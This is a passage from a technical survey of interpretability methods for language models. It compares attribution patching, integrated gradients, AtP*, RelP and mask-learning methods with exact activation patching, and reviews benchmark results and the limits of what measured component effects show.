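Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) derived the score this way in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* to look for neurons that support knowledge about different countries. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the probability of the right answer and kept the highest value over all tokens. To exclude neurons that only help with multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the score on a version of the test with answer choices but no questions. They also excluded neurons that scored highly on reading exercises whose answer was a country named in the text. Switching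 off the remaining neurons, fewer than 1% of the total, lowered scores on tests of cultural knowledge by up to 30%.

Because the method keeps the maximum over tokens, it can miss components that suppress an answer. A neuron that helps slightly at one token and does great harm at another gets a small positive score.

Gradient times activation also has the problems of replacing activations with zero. If a neuron has an activation of 5 on every prompt and a gradient of 1, its score is 5. Attribution patching gives it a score of 0 for any pair of prompts, because its activation is the same on both and so cannot explain why the model answers them differently.

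### Why the size of the gradient is not enough

A researcher can rank components without a second prompt by using the length of the gradient, $\lVert \nabla F(a) \rVert$. Like adding small Gaussian noise to the component, this measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change of fixed size. It doesn't account for how far, or in which direction, the activation moves between prompts.

Suppose component A has a gradient of 5 and the same activation on both prompts, while component B has a gradient of 0.5 and an activation that changes by 10. Ranking by gradient puts A first, but patching A does nothing, while patching B changes the output by about 5. For vectors, direction also matters. With a gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a change of $(4, -3)$, the estimated effect is $3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot (-3) = 0$, although both vectors have length 5.

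Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation also makes the estimate independent of the activation's scale. If a researcher rescales a ReLU neuron without altering what the model computes, the gradient and the change in activation scale by reciprocal factors, so their product stays the same, as does the exact effect of patching.

### A flat curve and the path across it

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the slope at the starting point differs greatly from the average slope over the whole change. For example, when the input to the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, moves from 6 to 0, the output falls from 0.9975 to 0.5, a change of $-0.498$. The slope at 6 is only 0.00247, so the estimate is $-6 \times 0.00247 = -0.015$, about 1/34 of the true change. When the input moves from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.5, about three times the true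 change.

Missing a component's effect does more harm than overestimating it. A researcher who checks the highest-scoring components by patching them will soon discover an overestimate, but will probably never test a component whose effect the gradient missed.

Measuring the activation after the non-linear function instead of before it removes part of the problem. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input falls from 3 to −5, so its output falls from 3 to 0, and each unit of that output adds 1 to the output measure. Patching the neuron in either place changes the measure by −3. The estimate is also −3 when computed from the neuron's output, but it is −8 when computed from the input. Kramár and colleagues therefore score neurons after the non-linear function.

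Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two values. For a single activation, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes the result exact:

$$F(a') - F(a) = (a' - a)\int_0^1 F'\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\,dt$$

The method is called integrated gradients. In practice, one computes the gradient at a finite number of points. For the sigmoid, if the path is split into three equal parts, the slopes at their midpoints, 5, 3 and 1, are 0.0066, 0.0452 and 0.1966. Their average is 0.0828, and multiplying by −6 gives $-0.497$, which is almost exactly right. With so few points, their placement matters. Using the slopes at the end of each part, at 4, 2 and 0, would give $-0.745$.

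The steep half of the path, from 3 to 0, accounts for 91% of the change, and the flatter half, from 6 to 3, accounts for the other 9%. A plain gradient uses only the endpoint, where the output may be flat, so *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examines how much the flat and steep regions contribute in real networks.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise checking that the scores add up to the total change in output, and computing more gradients if they do not.

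Integrated gradients are unnecessary for a single component, because one patched run gives its exact effect. They save computation only when many components share a path, for example when all neurons in a layer move together from their clean values to their reference values. Each neuron's score is then its share of the joint effect, which can differ from the effect of changing that neuron alone.

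Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an output that is the smaller of two inputs, which move from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$. The first input is smaller all along the path, so integrated gradients assign it the whole change of 1 and assign the second input nothing. Yet setting either input back to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. Another method, from the theory of cost sharing, averages over the possible orders of changing the inputs and assigns each input a half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two answers somewhat subjective.

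### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues found two common ways that attribution patching misses important components. The first involves the weights that an attention head computes over tokens. The head turns the current token into a vector called a query and each available token into a vector called a key. The dot product of query and key gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1.

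If only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid function of its score, so the sigmoid example above applies. Suppose a head attends to two tokens with scores 6 apart, giving weights of 0.9975 and 0.0025, and a new key makes the scores equal. Also suppose the output measure rises by 4 per unit of weight on the first token and does not depend on the weight on the second. Attribution patching estimates that the first token's weight changes by $-0.015$, so its estimate of the key's effect is $-0.015 \times 4 = -0.06$. The weight actually falls by 0.498, which lowers the output measure by about 2 if the rest of the model is linear.

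The repair is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on. For a query, the experimenter combines the clean keys with the query from the reference prompt, applies the softmax, and computes

$$\hat I = \sum_k \left(A_k^{\text{patched}} - A_k^{\text{clean}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_k}$$

where $A_k$ is the attention weight on token $k$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the output measure.

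Correcting keys takes more work, because every later token's query uses them. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, recomputing all the weights for each replaced key would take on the order of $T^3$ operations. But a new key changes only one score for each query, so the weights on the other tokens stay in the same proportion to one another. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the new key raises the first to 0.8, the others shrink to 0.12 and 0.08. Kramár and colleagues use this shortcut to reduce the work to the order of $T^2$ operations. Correcting all queries and keys then takes less computation than two forward passes.

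In Pythia-12B, many of the components that plain attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights, as expected if saturation were the cause. The repair does not correct the error from later non-linear functions, which the method still approximates as linear.

### Effects that cancel

The second failure arises when a component affects the output by several routes whose effects have opposite signs. Suppose a neuron raises the output measure by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through a later layer, so its true effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the decrease by 11%, the estimate becomes $10 - 9.99 = 0.01$, which is a hundred times too small.

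Kramár and colleagues' repair, which they call GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which is equivalent to holding that output at its clean value. The component's score is

$$\hat c(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat I_\ell(n)\right|$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped. The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero.

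If the neuron above is in layer 3 of a 12-layer model and its negative effect passes through layer 8, dropping layer 8 gives an estimate of 10, dropping layer 3 gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten layers gives 0.01. The score is $10.1/11 \approx 0.92$, high enough to flag the neuron. It is close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence, since the same neuron in a 36-layer model would score about 0.30. GradDrop is therefore better for flagging components than for measuring their effects.

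Kramár and colleagues checked their explanation on the three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop had helped most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so the other routes must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation was the cause there too, it must have been between two indirect routes.

GradDrop takes $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if it reuses intermediate results. It is most useful for a single pair of prompts. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompt, so a neuron whose effects cancel on one pair will often stand out on another, and averaging over many pairs already reduces the problem. Kramár and colleagues call the combination of GradDrop and the repair for attention AtP\*.

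Errors in the approximation are sometimes useful. Activation patching can show little effect for a name mover head that normally contributes to the answer, because backup heads compensate when it is patched. This compensation relies on non-linear changes in attention, which a linear estimate reproduces badly. Nanda expects such an estimate to give the head a large score, possibly with the wrong sign, and so to draw attention to a component that activation patching would miss.

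### Large activations

Nanda compared estimated and exact effects on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for the outputs, queries, keys and values of attention heads, but poorly for the whole residual stream, even near the final layer, where Nanda had expected the model to be almost linear.

The main reason is normalisation. As in the earlier formula for small disturbances, any part of a change that lies along the current state contributes nothing to the gradient estimate, so the estimate can be badly wrong when the change is large. Kramár and colleagues analyse a toy model that only rescales a vector to length 1. Let the clean state be $(1, 0)$.

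| Reference state | True output | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate with a fixed divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(0.5, 0)$ |

In the first row, the gradient estimate adds the new content without removing the old. In the second, it predicts no change even though the state reverses completely. Nanda suggests treating the number the layer divides by as a constant during the backward pass. This gives the right answer in both cases but the wrong one in the third row, where the patch only halves the state's length. Normalisation cancels that change, but an estimate with a fixed divisor does not account for the cancellation. According to Kramár and colleagues, fixing the divisor generally helps when the two states are more than 60 degrees apart and often makes the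 estimate worse when they are closer.

This problem usually doesn't arise for a single head or neuron. The change in its output is small compared with the whole residual stream. In a space of many dimensions, the change is also nearly at right angles to the stream unless the two are strongly correlated, so normalisation hardly affects the estimate.

Large activations also carry several pieces of information that later layers may combine. Suppose a neuron detects "Bill Gates" by multiplying a signal for "Bill" by a signal for "Gates", and both signals go from 0 to 1. Both gradients are zero at the starting point, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Patching the whole state changes both signals and gives the correct effect of 1. If only one signal is patched, both methods give zero.

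Gradient estimates were also poor for the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Nanda describes this layer as an extension of the token embeddings. The model only receives whole tokens, so there is little reason for the layer's output to vary smoothly along the line between the vectors for two names.

### Gradients averaged over noise

A gradient can also be misleading when the output fluctuates on a very small scale. For example, the function $F(a) = a + 0.1\sin(50a)$ is almost a straight line with slope 1 over any sizeable distance. But its derivative, $1 + 5\cos(50a)$, swings between −4 and 6, so the gradient at a single point could be almost any value in that range.

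SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, computes the gradient at several randomly perturbed inputs and takes the average:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla F(x + \epsilon_k)$$

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe SmoothGrad as a response to noisy gradients in maps of which parts of an input matter. In the example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is wide enough to average out the fluctuations. The expected result is almost exactly 1, but with 50 draws the standard error is about 0.5. SmoothGrad estimates the same smoothed gradient as adding noise to all neurons at once and correlating that noise with the output. It needs a backward pass for each draw, but each pass gives every neuron's gradient without interference between neurons.

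Estimating the effect of patching would still require multiplying the average gradient by the change in activation. Adding noise also corrects only a small part of the error caused by saturation. For the sigmoid at 6, noise with a standard deviation of 2 raises the average slope from 0.0025 to about 0.012. This improves the estimate for moving to 0 from $-0.015$ to $-0.073$, about a seventh of the true change. Half of the noise moves the input away from 0, where the curve is even flatter, whereas integrated gradients follow the path to the replacement value.

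### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Jafari and colleagues' method, relevance patching (RelP), replaces the gradient in the attribution patching formula with a term from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among its inputs one layer at a time. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it treats some quantities that depend on the activations as constants.

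| Part of the model | What the backward pass holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation layer | the number by which the layer divides |
| Activation function such as GELU | the ratio of output to input |
| Product of two activations (in gated MLPs) | half of the product |
| Attention | the attention weights |

The computation still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In their experiments, Jafari and colleagues left out the rule for attention and used the rule for products only in models with gated MLPs. They report that RelP usually agrees with activation patching much better than the ordinary gradient does, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs.

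The rule for normalisation holds the divisor fixed, as in the toy model. The rule for activation functions replaces the slope at the current point with the slope of a line from the origin to that point. This is exact when the replacement value is zero, because GELU outputs zero for an input of zero, but it does not solve saturation. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below it. For example, when the input goes from −2 to 2, the output rises by exactly 2. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of −0.34, which has the wrong sign, and the modified rule gives 0.09.

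Halving the gradient through a product prevents double counting. Suppose a component with activation $a = 1$ feeds both factors of the product $3a \times 4a = 12$. Setting it to zero reduces the product by 12, but gradient times activation gives 24, because the gradient counts the route through each factor in full. Halving the gradient gives the correct 12. If two separate components supply the factors, however, setting either one to zero still reduces the product by 12. In that case the ordinary gradient correctly gives each component a score of 12, while halving it gives each a score of 6.

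These rules are designed to conserve the total score from layer to layer. Patching effects are not conserved in this way, as the last example shows, so the justification for using RelP to estimate them is experimental.

Sundararajan and colleagues raised a more basic objection to relevance propagation in 2017. They constructed two small ReLU networks that give the same output for every input, one of which subtracts 1 before a ReLU and the other after it. Relevance propagation divided the credit between the inputs differently in the two networks. The objection applies even to researchers who study components and care about how the network is built, because the effect of patching a component depends only on how the output varies with its activation. If two versions of the later layers compute the same function but give the component different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Sarpong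 and Commey ask researchers to report the reference value, the path and the backward rule, among other choices.

Researchers have nevertheless adopted the method quickly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses it for restoration and computes the modified gradient on the corrupted prompt. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose neurons for an intervention that makes a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, without examples in the prompt. The "neurons" here are the coordinates of attention heads' outputs at the last token, and Llama 3.2 3B has 86,016 of them.

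For each neuron, they computed the average difference in activation between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none. They multiplied this difference by the modified gradient of the correct answer's logit, averaged over the prompts without examples. Starting with the neurons that had the highest products, they then added each neuron's average difference to its activation.

When Ernst and colleagues tested the shortlist on the translation task, intervening on some of the 16 neurons with the highest estimated effects in Llama 3.2 3B lowered the logit of the right answer. The logit did not change in proportion to the strength of the intervention, and pairs of neurons from different layers interacted. Ernst and colleagues therefore used the gradient scores only as a starting point. An optimiser then adjusted the choice of neurons and the strength of the intervention on each for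 up to 50 steps, recomputing the gradient with the current intervention in place. Across 12 tasks and three models, between 1 and 64 neurons were typically enough, and a substantial share of the final neurons had not been on the original shortlist.

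## Tests of perturbation and gradient scores against each other

In their 2022 causal tracing paper, Meng and colleagues compared maps made by restoring activations with maps made from integrated gradients for five factual prompts. They computed the integrated gradients using 50 points on each path and plotted the length of the resulting vector for every hidden state, MLP output and attention output. Unlike the causal traces, the gradient maps were scattered and did not highlight the last subject token or the middle MLP layers.

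The comparison shows that two procedures can produce different maps for the same prompt, but not which map is better. Meng and colleagues judged the maps by eye and did not calculate how closely the maps agreed. They had also chosen these five prompts as examples of the pattern in causal traces, so causal tracing was bound to show it.

The maps also differ in more than the use of gradients. Suppose an experimenter starts from the corrupted run, moves one hidden state from its corrupted to its clean value, integrates the gradient along the way and adds up the coordinates' contributions. The total equals the indirect effect from causal tracing, so the two maps would match. Meng and colleagues instead plotted the length of the vector of contributions. If two coordinates contribute +3 and −3, the sum is 0 but the length is about 4.2, so the state looks important even though its contributions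 cancel. The scattered maps are therefore weak evidence against gradient scores in general.

### The cost of finding the largest effects

Kramár and colleagues compared the methods by counting forward passes. They first measured the exact effect of every component to identify the $K$ components with the largest effects. They then ranked the components with each method and tested them from the top of the ranking until they had found all $K$. $C_K$ is the total number of passes used for ranking and testing.

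Suppose a method spends 4 passes on its ranking and places the ten most important components at positions 1 to 9 and 500. Finding all ten costs 504 passes, but finding nine of them costs only 13. A perfect ranking that cost nothing would need 10. To summarise a whole curve of such costs, the researchers compare it with the perfect ranking and average on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{relative cost} = \exp\left(\frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{C_K}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}\right)$$

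The weights $1/K$ stop the largest values of $K$ from dominating the average.

The models were Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. A component was either an MLP neuron at one token or a head's query, key, value or output at one token. For neurons, one prompt gave the city Barcelona and asked for the country, and the reference prompt did the same with Beijing. Pythia-12B has 737,280 MLP neurons and the prompt has seven tokens, so there are about 5.2 million neuron-token pairs. Testing them in random order would take 2.6 million runs on average to reach the most important one.

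Patching random subsets or blocks of components took fewer passes than patching components one by one, and attribution patching took fewer still. AtP\*, which corrects attribution patching's errors from saturated attention and cancellation, did best when the goal was to find every top component. The corrections mattered less when finding 90% of them was enough, because plain attribution patching missed only a small minority. AtP\* also looks worse on prompts where there are no more components to find, because its GradDrop step adds backward passes.

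Gradient scores might be unusually accurate on closely matched prompts, so Kramár and colleagues also tested a pair of unrelated text fragments. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on this pair. It also did well on two larger sets, one with 120 pairs for indirect object identification and one in which the model chose between "a" and "an". For such sets, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and the attention repair for queries and keys. They recommend the full AtP\* for single pairs.

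These experiments tested the ranking of the estimated effects, not their sizes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also compares sizes, for whole layers of two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, estimated and exact effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect for one type of change to the input, but the exact effect was negative. For the other types, the estimates were reasonable in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones. The effects of whole layers are hard to estimate with gradients, but the good result in GR00T shows that accuracy also depends on the model.

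### A bound on the components that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues use random subsets to limit how large an effect the gradient scores could have missed. For each untested component $n$, let $d_n$ be its estimated effect from the subsets and $s_n$ the standard error of that estimate. To decide whether the true effect could be as large as $\theta$, they calculate

$$t_n = \frac{\theta - |d_n|}{s_n}$$

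A high value means that an effect of size $\theta$ would rarely produce an estimate as small as the one observed. With $d_n = 0.02$ and $s_n = 0.01$, effects above about 0.043 can be ruled out with 99% confidence, since $0.02 + 2.33 \times 0.01 \approx 0.043$. The bound for all untested components together is the smallest $\theta$ that can be ruled out for every one of them.

The bound needs no correction for the number of tests, because one component that fails is enough to raise it. But it loosens as the number of components grows. Among 100,000 components with no effect and independent errors, the largest $|d_n|$ would typically be about 4.4 standard errors. The 99% bound would then be nearly 7 standard errors, and halving it would take four times as many runs.

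Kramár and colleagues set aside the 1,024 components with the highest AtP\* scores and applied the test to the rest. On a single prompt pair, the bound fell to the largest missed effect fairly early. On a set of pairs, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. The second case also takes relatively little compute because each run can use a new pair, whereas testing 1,024 components on each of 120 pairs would take 122,880 runs.

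The bound assumes that the estimates are roughly Gaussian and nearly unbiased. Interactions between components violate the second assumption.

### Keeping only the selected components

A set of components with large individual effects may not produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. The MIB benchmark tests this directly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark uses a model on a task only if the model's accuracy is at least 75%.

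A method submits a score for every component, or for every connection between components. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring 0.1%, then larger shares up to 50%, and sets everything else to its value on a matched prompt with a different answer. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the two answers, $N$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything replaced. If the logit difference is 3 in the full model, −3 with everything replaced and 1.5 with only the circuit kept, the faithfulness is $4.5/6 = 0.75$. A circuit that leaves out components which suppress the right answer might reach a logit difference of 6, and a faithfulness of 1.5.

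MIB plots faithfulness against circuit size and computes two areas. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. The three pairings for which Arad and colleagues report exact patching of connections give these CPR scores:

| How the connections were ranked | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
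|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, path between the inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of three gradient scores and a learned mask | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

Exact patching never did worse than attribution patching, an approximation of it that takes less compute. But integrated gradients beat exact patching in both Qwen-2.5 columns, and an entry in the 2025 competition that averaged four methods beat it in all three columns.

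An estimate can do better than the exact value here because MIB tests circuits rather than the effects of single components. Suppose two heads $A$ and $B$ can each supply the answer alone, so that the output is $A + B - AB$. Both heads equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the matched one. Patching either head alone leaves the output at 1, so both get an exact effect of 0, and a third head that adds only 0.1 would rank above them. Integrated gradients move both heads together. At a fraction $t$ of the way from the matched to the clean prompt, the gradient for $A$ is $1 - t$, which averages to 0.5 over the path. Each head therefore gets a score of 0.5, and a circuit chosen by these scores keeps a head that can supply the answer.

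### Matryoshka attribution

In September 2026 a mask-learning method took the lead on MIB by a wide margin. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn one score $s_i$ for each component. At every training step they draw a circuit size $k$ at random and turn the scores into masks

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and the constant $c_k$ makes the masks add up to $k$. With two components, scores of 2 and 0 and $k = 1$, the constant is −1 and the masks are 0.73 and 0.27. Like other soft masks, these mix each component's current output with its value on the matched prompt, and a mask of 1 leaves the output unchanged. Gradient descent then changes the scores to favour the right answer. Since $k$ changes at every step, one ranking has to work for all sizes, and each small circuit lies inside the larger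 ones like a Russian doll.

The method's average CPR for connections on the official leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Arora and colleagues also ranked whole heads and MLP layers, so the method can be compared directly with one-by-one patching. The table gives averages over 12 model-task pairs on MIB's validation data.

| Method | Passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
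| Patching one by one, restoration | 63,000–144,000 forward | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Patching one by one, disruption | 63,000–144,000 forward | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 backward | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 backward | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 backward | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Binary masks with a sparsity penalty | 3,000 backward | 1.48 | 0.31 |
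| Matryoshka attribution | 500 backward | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Compactness, a measure that Arora and colleagues introduce, rewards small circuits that preserve the answer.

Whether perturbation or gradients do better depends on the type of perturbation and the number of steps used to integrate the gradients. Disruption does better than integrated gradients with 5 steps but worse than integrated gradients with 10. Restoration does hardly better than a random ranking, which gets a CPR of about 0.25, possibly because these behaviours need several components at once and restoring one alone brings back little.

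Attribution patching did badly mainly because of the MLP layers; its ranking of heads was close to those from better methods. When Arora and colleagues ranked single MLP neurons in Llama-3.1 on eight other tasks, attribution patching had a slightly higher average CPR than integrated gradients (1.49 against 1.47) but lower compactness (0.48 against 0.60).

They also tested attribution patching with absolute values, as Kramár and colleagues use it, and found a CPR between 0.77 and 0.95. This is probably because absolute values give high ranks to components that suppress the answer as well as those that support it. AtP\* changed these results by at most 0.03 in the eight pairings that have both scores, which is unsurprising because its attention repair concerns queries and keys, while this test ranks whole heads.

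Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, Matryoshka attribution's expected scores are a version of integrated gradients that gives most weight to the middle of the path, shifted to average zero. Later steps compute the gradient in a model already perturbed according to the current selection. A version without learning had a CPR of 1.33, about the same as integrated gradients with 10 steps, so most of the improvement to 2.06 comes from updating the selection.

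### What the benchmark scores reward

CPR can exceed 1 only if some circuits produce a larger logit difference than the full model. If faithfulness were 5.6 at every size, the CMD would be 4.6, far worse than the roughly 0.7 that random rankings get. A ranking with a high CPR can therefore identify components that strongly support an answer once the components opposing it are removed, but poorly describe how the intact model balances the two.

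CPR also gives little weight to small circuits. It measures area with circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits of up to 1% of the model take up 1% of the axis. A random ranking's score of 0.25 comes almost entirely from circuits larger than half the model, where faithfulness has to rise to 1.

To measure compactness, Arora and colleagues instead count how often the right answer still scores higher than the alternative, and give equal weight to every tenfold increase in circuit size. For connections, this reverses the order of the methods. On the validation data, integrated gradients had a lower CPR than Matryoshka attribution (1.56 versus 6.59) but a higher average compactness (0.93 versus 0.83). Drawing small circuit sizes more often during training raised Matryoshka attribution's compactness to 0.92 and lowered its CPR only to 6.29.

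*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026) compares Matryoshka attribution with JuntaLearner, a method that looks for interactions between components. On MIB's public test data, the two nearly tied on the paper's own summary score. JuntaLearner's circuits had better CMD, while Matryoshka attribution's had higher CPR. Most of that lead came from faithfulness above 1.

Kramár and colleagues instead compare scores with the exact effect of each component, as measured by patching. By that standard, a gradient score can at best equal patching, and the only open question is how much computation it saves. In tests that keep only the selected components, either method can do better, and the result depends partly on how closely a method's selection rule resembles the test.

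*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a case that favours interventions, comparing integrated gradients with ACDC, an older search that removes connections one at a time. In the four largest of its five models (up to 1.4 billion parameters), ACDC's circuits kept 79 to 99% of the original accuracy. Circuits of the same size chosen by integrated gradients kept 2 to 15%, and needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections to match ACDC. But according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, ACDC removes a connection only if the task score stays within a set tolerance. ACDC therefore checks each decision with much the same test later used to grade the circuit, and it needs a forward pass for every candidate connection.

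Integrated gradients scores connections along a path on which the whole input changes gradually. In the final test, the connections outside the circuit change completely and those inside do not. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that this takes the model off the path used to compute the scores, and gives this as a reason why its own path-based method selected more consistent circuits than integrated gradients, but not reliably more faithful ones.

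### Screening by gradient and testing by intervention

Most researchers can use both kinds of score. They can first rank all components by gradient and then patch the highest-ranked ones, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification. For the 352,256 MLP neurons of Llama-2-7B and 1,000 prompt pairs, computing the gradients takes about as much computation as 4,000 forward passes. Patching the top 1,000 neurons on every pair takes a million forward passes, and patching all neurons would take 352 million. If the second step adds small Gaussian noise instead of patching, the matching score for the first step is the squared gradient.

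Verification does nothing for components with scores too low to make the list, so recent work tries to repair the estimates before the cut. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) computes a reliability score for each head and recalculates only the doubtful estimates with a second-order term:

$$F(a') - F(a) \approx \delta^\top \nabla F(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

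An algorithm similar to a backward pass gives the product $H\delta$, which is used in the second-order correction to the gradient estimate, without computing the whole matrix of second derivatives $H$. For $F(a) = a^2$ and a move from 1 to 3, the gradient estimate of the change is 4, and the correction adds another 4 to give the true change of 8. The correction is less effective under saturation. When the input of a sigmoid falls from 6 to 0, the second-order estimate is −0.06, which is better than the gradient's −0.015 but still far from the true change of −0.50.

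*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses part of the computation available for exact tests to estimate the errors in gradient scores. On a single prompt, the errors for many components have the same sign, so exact measurements of a small sample give one correction for the rest. Over many prompts of the same task, the error for a given component tends to be similar, so exact measurements on a few prompts are enough to correct its average score. The single-prompt correction reduced error by up to 26% compared with using the same computation to test the components with the largest estimates.

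Averaging over prompts can also hide a component from both stages. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on only one clean prompt, for example because they responded to one name. Such a component has a small average effect even when it is measured accurately.

Components that can replace each other are harder to find. For the two heads with output $A + B - AB$, the gradient on the clean prompt and the exact effect of disrupting either head are both 0. The bound from random subsets hardly helps. If each component is included with a probability of 1%, a subset rarely contains the second head, so the average estimate for each head would be 0.01, although removing both loses the whole answer. Restoration finds these two heads but misses pairs in which both heads are necessary. A researcher can therefore screen in both directions, then keep only the selected components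 to see whether the behaviour survives.

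## What a large measured effect shows about a component

A large effect shows that one kind of change to a component altered the model's answer on a particular set of prompts. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for example that the model cannot do the task without the component or that the component stores a fact, but these conclusions need further evidence.

### Components that are necessary and components that are sufficient

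Suppose again that two components, A and B, each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An OR circuit, with output $A + B - AB$, produces the answer when either component is 1, and an AND circuit, with output $AB$, does so only when both are. Changing A alone affects the two circuits differently.

| Circuit | Output after restoring A in the corrupted run | Output after disrupting A in the clean run |
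|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 (the answer returns) | 1 (the answer survives) |
| AND | 0 (the answer stays lost) | 0 (the answer disappears) |

Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant attention heads to an OR circuit, and heads that depend on one another to an AND circuit.

One test is enough to support a narrow claim, either that the model needs A on these prompts (disruption) or that A can bring the answer back (restoration). A small effect in one test is a poor reason to dismiss a component, so a researcher should run both first. An effect only under restoration suggests that other components can do A's job, an effect only under disruption suggests that A depends on other components to produce the answer, and a large effect in both suggests that most of the relevant information passes through A.

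Both tests can still miss a component that matters. Suppose a model needs any two of three components to produce the answer. Disrupting one has no effect because the other two are enough, and when all three are disrupted, restoring one is not enough to recover the answer. Each component therefore has zero effect in both tests, and only changing them in pairs reveals that they matter.

A component that restores the answer may also be only the last step of a longer computation. In an invented example by Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's activation brings back "Prize" even if the head's output is still corrupted, because the clean activation already reflects the head's effect. Restoring the head alone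 does nothing, since "Peace" is still corrupted. Disrupting activations instead identifies the head, the neuron and both words. Path patching can test whether the head works through the neuron, because it changes the head's output only in the input to one chosen later component.

### Compensation by later layers

Disruption can also make a component look unimportant because later layers respond to the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. They measured each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output itself adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the experimenter replaces the layer's output with its value on another prompt and lets later layers recompute.

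The total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect if disrupting a layer also damages the later layers that rely on it. McGrath and colleagues found that it was smaller for most prompts and layers. When they disrupted attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and MLP layers near the end of the model, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less.

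When middle layers were disrupted, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 1 logit would therefore show a total effect of about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

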